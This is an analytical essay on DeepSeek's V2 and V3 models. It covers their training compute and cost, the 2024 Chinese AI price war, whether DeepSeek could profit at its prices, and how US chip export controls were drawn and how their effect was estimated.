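Some Americans noticed at once how little computing power V2 had needed. In their article on the model, Patel and Nishball also calculated that its training had taken a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a fifth of that used for Llama 3 70B. They called the V2 paper "probably the best one this year" for the information it shared.

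A week after the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a colleague of Amodei's, called V2 "significantly more efficient than other models in its class" in his newsletter, *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024). He predicted that "Made in China" would become a thing for AI models, as it had for electric cars and drones, and wrote that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood Nvidia's programming software. He concluded that China had many teams capable of real invention despite the export restrictions.

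Clark's remarks became stronger in translation, and the Chinese interviewer had him saying that Chinese models would be a force to be reckoned with. Liang was less excited. He told the interviewer that there were no wizards, only recent graduates and doctoral students, none of whom had come back from abroad. He said V2 was quite an ordinary innovation by American standards, and that it surprised people because it came from a Chinese company. One of the younger researchers had thought of latent attention, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

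V2 and the two American reactions to it became public only three or four weeks before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June. The interview with Liang came out a month after the essay.

### Estimating the training compute

Anyone could check the claim about GPT-4 with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because the experts that aren't used for a token require no arithmetic.

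DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion, or 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is about twenty times as large. For V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Rule of thumb (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
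| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch's estimate of V3's training compute is 3 per cent above the figure from the rule of thumb, which should be slightly low because it leaves out the arithmetic of attention. On either figure, V3 needed about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and it was clearly the better model.

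Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens as it reported, the compute would double to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than a third of GPT-4's.

The reported chip time gives a second check. Epoch AI assumes that an H800 can do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for most of the work. DeepSeek ran 2,048 of these chips for 55 days, which allowed for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The training run needed 23 per cent of that. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum, but 23 per cent is still unimpressive. Epoch concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

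DeepSeek's V3 took fewer chip hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because it needed less arithmetic. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, noted that Llama took 30.8 million chip hours, eleven times as many as V3. By the rule of thumb it also took eleven times as many operations, so the two companies got about the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip hour. DeepSeek's 8-bit format should in theory be twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one, but the traffic between experts seems to have used up most of that advantage.

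DeepSeek still had to make the 8-bit format accurate enough. In a preliminary test, the H800's way of adding up 8-bit products caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals, and gave small groups of numbers their own scale so that one extreme value would not make the rest less accurate. When it trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats, the training error differed by less than 0.25 per cent between the formats. DeepSeek presented V3 as the first proof that 8-bit training worked for a very large model. Patel and colleagues replied that leading American companies had been training this way for some time. Both claims could be true, since the American companies had published little about it.

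### The $5.6 million figure

The most famous number in the V3 report comes from a short table:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training for use as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price and a reasonable one. In May, Patel and Nishball had put the cost of a server with eight H800s in China at about $15 an hour, or $1.88 per chip. In *DeepSeek v3*, a commentary from around the turn of the year, Zvi thought $2 was "if anything high".

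The figure is the price of the chip time for one successful training run. DeepSeek states directly below the table that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a model in the R1 series, whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's final training. V3 also reused latent attention and the finer experts from V2, and DeepSeek had already paid for that research.

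Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in early January 2025, guessed that the experiments for V3's main training had used two to four times the reported compute. At the same $2 an hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. The article put the cost of running the whole company for a year closer to $500 million, partly because the V3 paper lists 139 technical authors and large clusters are expensive to own.

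At the end of January, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They compared the $6 million headline figure for V3 to one item in a product's bill of materials. The $1.6 billion covers more than V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. The estimate also depends on how many chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders disputed.

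DeepSeek's $6 million was for one training run, that of V3, so it isn't comparable to the billions that American companies were spending in total, though people often compared the two after R1 came out. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Amodei gave no exact number and was defending his company against a competitor, but his figure, like DeepSeek's, is for training a single model.

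The GPU-hours are a better guide than the dollar cost to how many chips are needed. Going by the hours, a company with 2,048 H800s could do the final training of a model in the class of GPT-4o in under two months. It would need more chips or more time for the research needed to work out how to train it.

All of this was public before R1 appeared. On 26 December 2024 Willison called the $5,576,000 "by far the most interesting detail" of the paper, and according to Zvi, CNBC had already covered the low cost. The stock market reacted a month later, on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value, or $600 billion according to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then many people were quoting V3's cost as if it were R1's. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $1 million, and ITPro's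 *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reports that DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000.

Anyone writing about a race in early January could therefore have used the V3 figure. The main documents of 2024 could draw only on V2, since even the paper by Zelikow, Schmidt and their co-authors came out three weeks before V3.

### Liang's fourfold estimate

Liang himself thought China was less efficient than the United States. In the July interview he estimated that the best Chinese work "might" need twice the computing power for the same result because of weaker model design and training methods, and double that because it learned less from the same data, or four times as much in total. He said DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

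Liang's figure, that Chinese companies needed four times as much compute as American ones, is compatible with the calculation that DeepSeek's V2 came close to GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, because the two have different baselines. The V2 calculation uses GPT-4, which was fourteen months old when V2 came out. Liang was comparing China with the best methods in the world in mid-2024, most of which American companies kept secret. DeepSeek could therefore be far more efficient than OpenAI was when it trained GPT-4, but less efficient than OpenAI was by mid-2024.

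Liang considered Llama's design about two generations behind the international frontier, so DeepSeek could be more efficient than Meta without being more efficient than OpenAI. But if V2 was five times as efficient as Llama 3 70B, and the best American companies were four times as efficient as DeepSeek, they must have been twenty times as efficient as Meta, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation may be that Meta trained a fairly small model on an enormous amount of text, which wastes training compute but reduces the compute needed to run the model. Liang may also have been describing Chinese companies in general, with DeepSeek already ahead of the rest.

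Liang's estimate deserves some weight because he had little to gain from saying that his country's best work was a quarter as efficient as the competition's. The admission was unlikely to impress investors, and he said he wasn't looking for any. But he knew American methods only from the outside, and an estimate made by combining two "twofold" gaps sounds like a rough impression.

Epoch AI later guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a six-month lag is a factor of two, and Liang's factor of four is a lag of a full year. Both guesses could be right if DeepSeek was better than the Chinese average or caught up somewhat between July and January.

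### How much of V2's saving was ordinary progress?

Developers everywhere keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so V2's twentyfold saving should be set against what fourteen months of normal progress would have brought. The answer depends on the rate:

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Expected saving after 14 months | Part of V2's twentyfold saving left to explain |
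|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |
| 4-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 1.4-fold |

The lowest rate comes from a paper that Amodei's team published in 2020. In January 2025 Amodei thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then, and guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Patel and colleagues also give fourfold as the usual estimate. They attribute the tenfold figure to Amodei, though he doesn't use it as his yearly rate in his own essay.

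At the middle rate, ordinary progress explains a factor of five and leaves a factor of four unexplained. Some of the remainder is due to V2 being slightly weaker than GPT-4, since a weaker model needs less compute. The two training runs were also further apart than the releases, because OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If the runs were twenty months apart, a fourfold yearly gain accounts for a factor of ten and leaves a factor of about two, before any allowance for V2's lower scores.

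Amodei made the same kind of argument about V3. He expected normal progress to make a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, so a model of V3's quality should by then have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. Epoch's estimates of training compute give almost exactly that ratio, which would put V3 on trend, though Epoch calls its figure for Sonnet, 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, "speculative". The result also depends on Amodei's judgement of how much better his company's model was. If the two models were equally good, V3 was about twice as efficient as the trend predicted.

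DeepSeek kept up with the trend in efficiency largely through its own inventions. Companies didn't become more efficient automatically. Meta had more chips and strong incentives to be efficient, yet its Llama 3 70B, released within weeks of V2, took about twice as much compute as V3, and V3 was much better. Amodei conceded that this was the first time a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

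### Can efficiency make up for missing chips?

Efficiency helps a company catch up only if its rivals don't become equally efficient. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that if companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute adopt the same trick as the leaders, the gap remains tenfold. DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy any improvement almost immediately. American companies published much less and were harder to copy, so over time DeepSeek's openness would tend to preserve the American lead in compute.

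If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need 25,000 in a year and about 6,000 in two. A shortage of chips would then delay China in reaching a particular level of capability but not prevent it. The American advantage in chips could therefore give some comfort to race advocates who feared that China would overtake the United States, but much less to those who feared that China would get a certain dangerous capability at all.

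People also disagreed about whether the shortage had made DeepSeek efficient. Zvi thought a limited supply of H800s had forced the company to use compute more efficiently, but he still counted this as an argument for strict controls, because it showed that the lack of chips hurt. Amodei believed that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so he denied that the controls were the main cause. Liang believed in July 2024 that the bans on shipments of advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been.

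## The price war of 2024 and what prices showed about capability

V2's design made it cheap to run, and DeepSeek passed much of the saving on to its customers. Its low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The companies published their prices and newspapers reported the cuts, but the prices were hard to interpret. A model's price depends on what it costs to run, how much money the seller is willing to lose, and how much the buyer thinks the product is worth.

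Developers who build a model into their own software pay one price for the tokens they send (input) and usually a higher one for the tokens the model generates (output). Prices here are per million tokens. One yuan was worth about 14 US cents.

### Sixteen days in May

At the start of May 2024 the best Chinese models were not cheap. Baidu, the search company, charged 120 yuan ($16.50) per million tokens of output from Ernie 4.0, and OpenAI charged $15 for the same amount from GPT-4o when it came out that month.

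DeepSeek launched V2 on 6 May at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* dates the price war from that release. Five days later Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, cut the price of its GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, entered the price war on 15 May, charging 0.8 yuan for input to its main model, Doubao Pro. Tan Dai, the head of its cloud business, called this 99.3 per cent below the industry average (Lv, 2024, *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*). His average was 120 yuan, the same as Baidu's price for output from its most expensive model. Doubao Pro's input price was 20 per cent below V2's.

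On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5. Four hours later Baidu made Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free. Tencent and iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, followed the next day (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI kept Yi-Large at 20 yuan and said price wars only cause losses on all sides.

A second round at the end of the year concerned models that can read images. On 18 December ByteDance launched one at 3 yuan, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024). On 31 December Alibaba cut the price of its own Qwen-VL-Max by 85 per cent, to the same 3 yuan, although SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba Cloud announces aggressive LLM price cuts* (2025) describes the new price as far below ByteDance's.

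In the table, a flagship is a company's best or main model of its kind, and a light model is a smaller one for simpler tasks.

| Date | Model | Price in yuan, or size of the cut | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | new model: 1 input, 2 output | flagship |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 → 1 | light |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 input | flagship |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 → 0.5 input | flagship, by most accounts |
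| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | free | light |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | free | light |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Standard | input −88%, output −50% | middle |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro | −70% | flagship |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | free | light |
| 18 December | ByteDance Doubao vision model | new model: 3 | flagship for images |
| 31 December | Alibaba Qwen-VL-Max | about 20 → 3 | flagship for images |

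Every model that became free was a light one, though newspapers sometimes obscured this. Zheng calls Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite Baidu's flagships, but *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) and *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* (Le) both describe them as lighter versions. iFlytek still charged 21 yuan for its top model, Spark 3.5 Max.

*人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis of the price war's causes and effects by two analysts at the Chinese think tank CCID, found that general-purpose text models had become almost free, while high-performance models that also handle images cost as much as before. Zhipu kept its best model, GLM-4, at 100 yuan, a hundred times the new price of GLM-3-Turbo. So the claim that "Chinese companies cut prices by 97 per cent" was true of only one model from one company.

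### Why a company might charge so little

When a model is cheap because it costs little to run, its price is evidence of engineering skill and of how many users the company can serve with the chips it has. But small, weak models are also cheap to run, so a price helps show how capable a model is only when compared alongside a test score. Baidu's Ernie Lite cost less than DeepSeek's V2, but that did not mean Baidu was ahead. V2 was remarkable because it was cheaper than Llama 3 70B and also scored higher.

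A company may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case the price reflects how much money it has and reveals nothing about its models. The large Chinese companies had an obvious motive to do this because they also rented out computing power. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reported that they were cutting model prices to stimulate their cloud businesses, which faced growing competition from telecom companies. Baidu's platform let customers use some models for free but charged them to adapt and host a model and to manage the data. Wang and Wang compared the price war to China's earlier battles over ride-hailing and food delivery, in which companies spent heavily on discounts to gain users. They added that the AI companies wanted users' conversations as training data.

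Finally, customers may be unwilling to pay more. This is the least flattering explanation for the Chinese companies, because it suggests that their models weren't yet very useful to businesses or that customers could easily replace one with another. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Yicai that the models' abilities had converged, so when one company cut its prices the others had to follow. Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, guessed that AI did perhaps 1 per cent of the work in a typical workflow (Cheng, 2024, *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*). In August, the research firm Gartner expected the cuts to have very little effect on businesses in the short term, partly because most had hardly begun to use the technology (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*).

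Demand grew at the new prices. Doubao's daily usage rose from 120 billion tokens in May to over 4 trillion by the end of the year, though an unknown share came from ByteDance's own apps. People wanted to use the models when they cost almost nothing, but the models may still not have been worth much to most customers.

Tan gave this explanation himself two years later. In KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, an interview from mid-2026, he said prices had fallen in 2024 because models "were only worth that much at the time". Prices moved in both directions in 2026. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99 per cent after DeepSeek released V4. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax raised theirs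 because demand was strong and computing capacity was short. Some companies could charge more once their models were more useful, which supports Tan's account for at least part of the market.

### Could DeepSeek make money on V2?

Outsiders could test whether V2's low price was a subsidy, and Patel and Nishball did so the day after its release. DeepSeek claimed that one server with eight H800 chips could produce more than 50,000 output tokens a second at its peak. That is 180 million tokens an hour, which would bring in $50.40 at $0.28 per million. Such a server cost about $15 an hour in China, so one running at full capacity would make a gross profit of $35.40 an hour, a margin of 70 per cent.

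No server is fully busy all the time. The share of peak output at which DeepSeek breaks even is

$15 / $50.40 ≈ 30%

or about 14,900 tokens a second. Below that, DeepSeek loses money on every hour of server time.

Leaving input tokens out of the calculation hardly affects the result. DeepSeek said that a server that only reads input could process 100,000 tokens a second. At $0.14 per million tokens, that would also bring in $50.40 an hour, so the break-even point is the same for both kinds of work. The result also doesn't depend much on the assumed cost of the server. At DeepSeek's own figure of $2 an hour per chip, the server costs $16 an hour and the break-even point rises to 32 per cent.

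The weak point in this calculation is the speed of 50,000 tokens a second, which DeepSeek itself reported for the best conditions. A server generates fewer tokens a second when it answers fewer users at once. If DeepSeek's servers reached half the claimed speed and were busy half the time, they would earn $12.60 an hour and lose money. Nobody outside the company could rule this out in May 2024.

Better evidence came in 2025, when DeepSeek published figures for the service that ran V3 and R1. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described an independent attempt to match them on H100s, the chips Nvidia based the H800 on. The table shows the revenue each speed would have produced at V2's output price.

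| Measurement | Output tokens a second per server | Earnings an hour at $0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's claimed peak for V2 | 50,000 | $50.40 |
| LMSYS, on H100s | 22,300 | $22.48 |
| DeepSeek's average for V3 and R1 | 14,800 | $14.92 |

DeepSeek's later average speed, which The Decoder reports, almost equals V2's break-even speed. But V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, while V2 uses 21 billion. If speed is inversely proportional to that number, V2 would have averaged about 26,000 tokens a second and earned $26 an hour.

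A whole day's traffic gives a more complete test because it includes input. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one day, with a server cost of $87,072. At V2's prices, the input would have brought in $85,120 and the output $47,040, for a total of $132,160. DeepSeek could therefore have sold its larger and better model at V2's prices and taken in about one and a half times the cost of the servers. However, more than half of the input was text that the system had already processed and stored. If DeepSeek had charged nothing for that part, revenue would have been about $84,000, slightly less than the cost of the servers.

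This test favors DeepSeek in two ways. It counts every token as paid for, but according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", partly because it charged for only some of its services. The test also leaves out idle servers, which DeepSeek moved to research at night. A company without that option would still have to pay for them.

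These figures exclude research and salaries, but they make it likely that DeepSeek charged roughly what V2 cost to run, or somewhat more, and therefore that V2's price was mainly a sign of efficiency.

### Did the larger companies sell at a loss?

In the July interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said DeepSeek's principle was neither to subsidise nor to make excessive profits, and that V2's price left a small margin above cost. He was surprised that other companies reacted so strongly.

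Patel and Nishball's 70 per cent margin assumed a server at its peak, so it can be consistent with the small margin Liang described. If "small" means 20 per cent above cost, each server earned about $18 an hour, or 36 per cent of the maximum, which is a believable level of use for a new service. KrASIA made the 70 per cent look better established than it was by citing DeepSeek's parent company as proof that large companies could still profit at these prices. The numbers were Patel and Nishball's, and KrASIA mistakenly gave their best-case profit of $35.40 as revenue.

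Liang was more critical of the other companies' cuts. He said Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product and kept its models comparable to V2 expensive, and Wang and Wang's figure for GLM-4 supports this. He thought ByteDance was the first to follow DeepSeek in cutting the price of a flagship model, and that this forced the other large companies to respond. Their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's, so he thought they were selling at a loss, as internet companies had done before.

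Some evidence supports this. Companies earn nothing on a free model, whatever it costs to run. Wang and Wang also thought the large companies were using income from their cloud businesses to pay for low prices. But Xiao, in *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*, cites unnamed sources who said that Doubao still had a positive gross margin after the cuts, and that the margin on the January 2025 version was 50 per cent. ByteDance's AI business as a whole still lost money because of its research spending.

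Neither side is neutral. Liang was a competitor who didn't know ByteDance's costs, and the sources for ByteDance's margin may well have worked there. Both could also be right, if ByteDance lost money on each token in May, when Liang was watching, and made money by December. Tan had said at the launch that heavy use greatly lowers the cost of each token, and Doubao's use grew 33-fold by the end of the year. TechNode's *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra low cost Doubao model* (2024) reported that Tan also credited the model's structure and a way of scheduling work across ByteDance's cloud, but outsiders couldn't check this as they could with V2, because Doubao's weights were not public.

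Zhipu's accounts also leave open whether price-war prices were below cost. Its gross margin was 56 per cent in 2024 and 41 per cent in 2025, according to Yicai's *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. The company as a whole therefore did not sell below cost, but in 2025 it earned 74 per cent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, where the price war mattered less. Growth in its lower-margin cloud business pulled the overall margin down.

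Liang was therefore probably right about the free models and possibly right about Doubao in its first months. A reader in 2024 had good reason to treat V2's price as evidence of efficiency, but very little reason to treat Baidu's that way.

### American prices in the same months

American companies were cutting prices too. *Prices Tumble*, a review from the end of 2024, found that OpenAI had lowered its prices by nearly 90 per cent between March 2023 and November 2024. It gives these prices in dollars:

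| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | late 2023 | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | August 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | late 2024 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | late 2024 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | December 2024 | 0.035 | 0.14 |

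In August, DeepSeek-V2's input price was an eighteenth of GPT-4o's. But V2 was a weaker model, so GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash may be fairer comparisons. Both cost about as much as V2, and by December Amazon's smallest Nova model was cheaper. Anyone who claimed in May that V2's price alone was a sign of a Chinese advantage would have had to withdraw most of the claim within a few months.

American start-ups subsidized prices too. Patel and Nishball wrote that they were losing their investors' money by selling access to open models from Meta and the French company Mistral. V2 undercut even these subsidized prices. In 2024, American cloud companies offered Llama 3 70B at an average of $0.78 for input and $0.95 for output, so V2 cost less than a fifth as much for input and less than a third as much for output.

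The two markets differed most clearly in their most advanced models. In September OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, more than GPT-4 Turbo had cost at its launch, and customers had no equivalent to switch to. Chinese companies were selling similar models to customers who could easily change supplier. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so low Chinese prices resulted mostly from competition between Chinese companies. In December ByteDance claimed that Doubao Pro was as good as GPT-4o at an eighth of the price, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Adds Image Recognition, 3D Generation to Doubao AI Assistant* (2024). Customers could check the price on a website, but they needed test results to judge whether the models were equally good.

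### How the Western press read the price war

Patel and Nishball were unusual in treating a Chinese model's price as a sign of technical strength. They based this view on their own calculation of what V2 cost to run and on its test scores.

The general business press mostly attributed the price cuts to a crowded market. Writing in Fortune on 22 May, Lim began with the Chinese habit of cutting prices drastically to fight off competition, compared the AI cuts to those for electric cars and cloud computing, and noted that China had over 200 language models. TechRadar's *AI price war kicks off in China after Alibaba slashes prices* likewise described companies fighting for customers and investment. This explanation fit the free models well, but Lim's article starts with ByteDance, nine days after the release of DeepSeek's V2, and doesn't mention DeepSeek, the one company whose price outsiders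 could trace to a cheaper design.

Coverage of the December price cuts was similar. CNBC's report, which NBC Miami carried, presented Alibaba's cut as a sign of growing competition for business customers. The German site heise online, in *Battle price at Alibaba*, attributed the cut to competition and the lack of differences between models, and added that Western markets were not immune.

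## Chip export controls and the estimates of their effect

The scores, training costs and prices of 2024 showed what Chinese companies could do with the chips they had. Their access to more chips depended largely on the American government, which had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Race advocates approved of these restrictions, and Amodei wanted stricter ones. It was hard to tell whether the restrictions worked, because nobody outside China had a reliable count of its chips and a ban on buying chips takes years to have its full effect.

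### What the rules measured

The first rule took effect on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the official text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, gives mainly military reasons for the rule. According to the Bureau, China was using advanced chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to watch its own citizens. The Bureau wanted to limit China's ability to buy such chips or develop AI for these purposes.

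The rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed by the size of the numbers it works with:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The score was the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. A chip that did 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored 4,800, and so did one that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Exporters needed a licence to sell a covered chip to China, and the Bureau reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the rule was a ban.

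Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions for being covered by the controls. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 met them easily. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the two banned chips but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Both new chips were legal because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions. DeepSeek's engineers later worked around the slower links when they trained V3.

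The Bureau closed this gap a year later. CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, says the rule of October 2023 dropped link speed, "the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips". The new rule was based on a chip's score, its score per square millimetre (the "performance density"), and whether the seller designed or marketed it for data centres. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. A chip that scored 1,600 or more needed one if its density was at least 5.92. A lower tier for data-centre chips started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

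The density criterion was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large banned chip with several small legal ones. The new criteria also covered some powerful gaming chips. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes an exception for these chips based on notifying the government.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9. It was 32 points below the lower tier.

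| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | barred | barred |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | barred | barred |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | legal | barred |
| H800 | 12,000 to 15,800 | 400 | legal | barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not yet on sale | legal |

The lower figure for the H800 is based on the speed Epoch AI assumed in its analysis of V3, and the higher one is based on Nvidia's figure for the H100.

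The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's score, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it is much better at serving users. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the record of the conversation from memory, and it often spends more time on this than on the arithmetic. Patel and colleagues note that the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, and that DeepSeek ran its models more efficiently on it for this reason. The 2023 rule didn't measure memory. This omission mattered more once companies started selling reasoning models, which produce thousands of tokens before they answer.

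The Bureau announced the third rule on 2 December 2024. It restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, if they moved more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. It also tightened the controls on chip-making equipment and put about 140 more companies under licensing requirements. Memory already built into a legal processor was exempt, so Nvidia could still sell the H20. The memory limit was aimed at Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which needed foreign memory for their own processors. Aschenbrenner had written six months earlier, in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, that China still used Western high-bandwidth memory and that "for some reason" nobody had restricted it.

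The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also dealt with routes around the ban. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries because officials worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China, and it covered chips that a Chinese company wanted to install in its own data centres abroad. A Chinese company could still rent computing time on the same chips from a foreign owner.

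### Why the effect comes late

An export ban stops new purchases, but a company keeps the chips it already has, and they work for years. Suppose two companies each own 10,000 chips when a ban begins. One quadruples its stock every year and the other can buy no more. After one year the first has four times as many chips as the second, and after two years it has sixteen times as many. The second company can still repeat any training run it has done before, and better methods can get more out of each run, so its models in the first year might wrongly suggest that the ban had failed.

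The real controls worked even more slowly, because the first rule left a large gap. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the restrictions. From October 2022 to November 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s, which did arithmetic as fast as the banned chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the strongest Chinese model of 2024, on H800s, which were legal until a year before the model's release. Patel and colleagues call this lag in the controls the key to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster.

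Some companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too suddenly. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and chip-making equipment. Chinese buyers still had thirteen months to stockpile AI chips, because the rule did not cover the A800 and H800.

DeepSeek-V3 was thus evidence that the 2022 rule had been badly drawn, but it showed little about the 2023 rule. That rule could not be fairly tested until American companies were training on large numbers of chips that China had never been able to buy legally.

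### Counting China's chips

In 2024, China could get access to AI chips by buying H20s, using old stock, renting chips abroad, smuggling them, or making its own. No official statistics covered all of these sources, and the public estimates varied a lot in quality.

Legal sales were the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia had to order its chips from suppliers that analysts could watch. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had produced over a million H20s, the chip it designed for China, in the previous nine months. Outsiders cannot check the figure, because it comes from the group's own model of the industry, which they sell to subscribers. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by the export rules' measure of processing performance, but they were considerably more useful than that for running models for users.

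Smuggling was much harder to measure. Reporters found traders in Chinese cities openly offering banned Nvidia chips, which proved that the trade existed but not how large it was. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling could therefore have supplied anything from a minor amount of computing power to as much as all the H20s.

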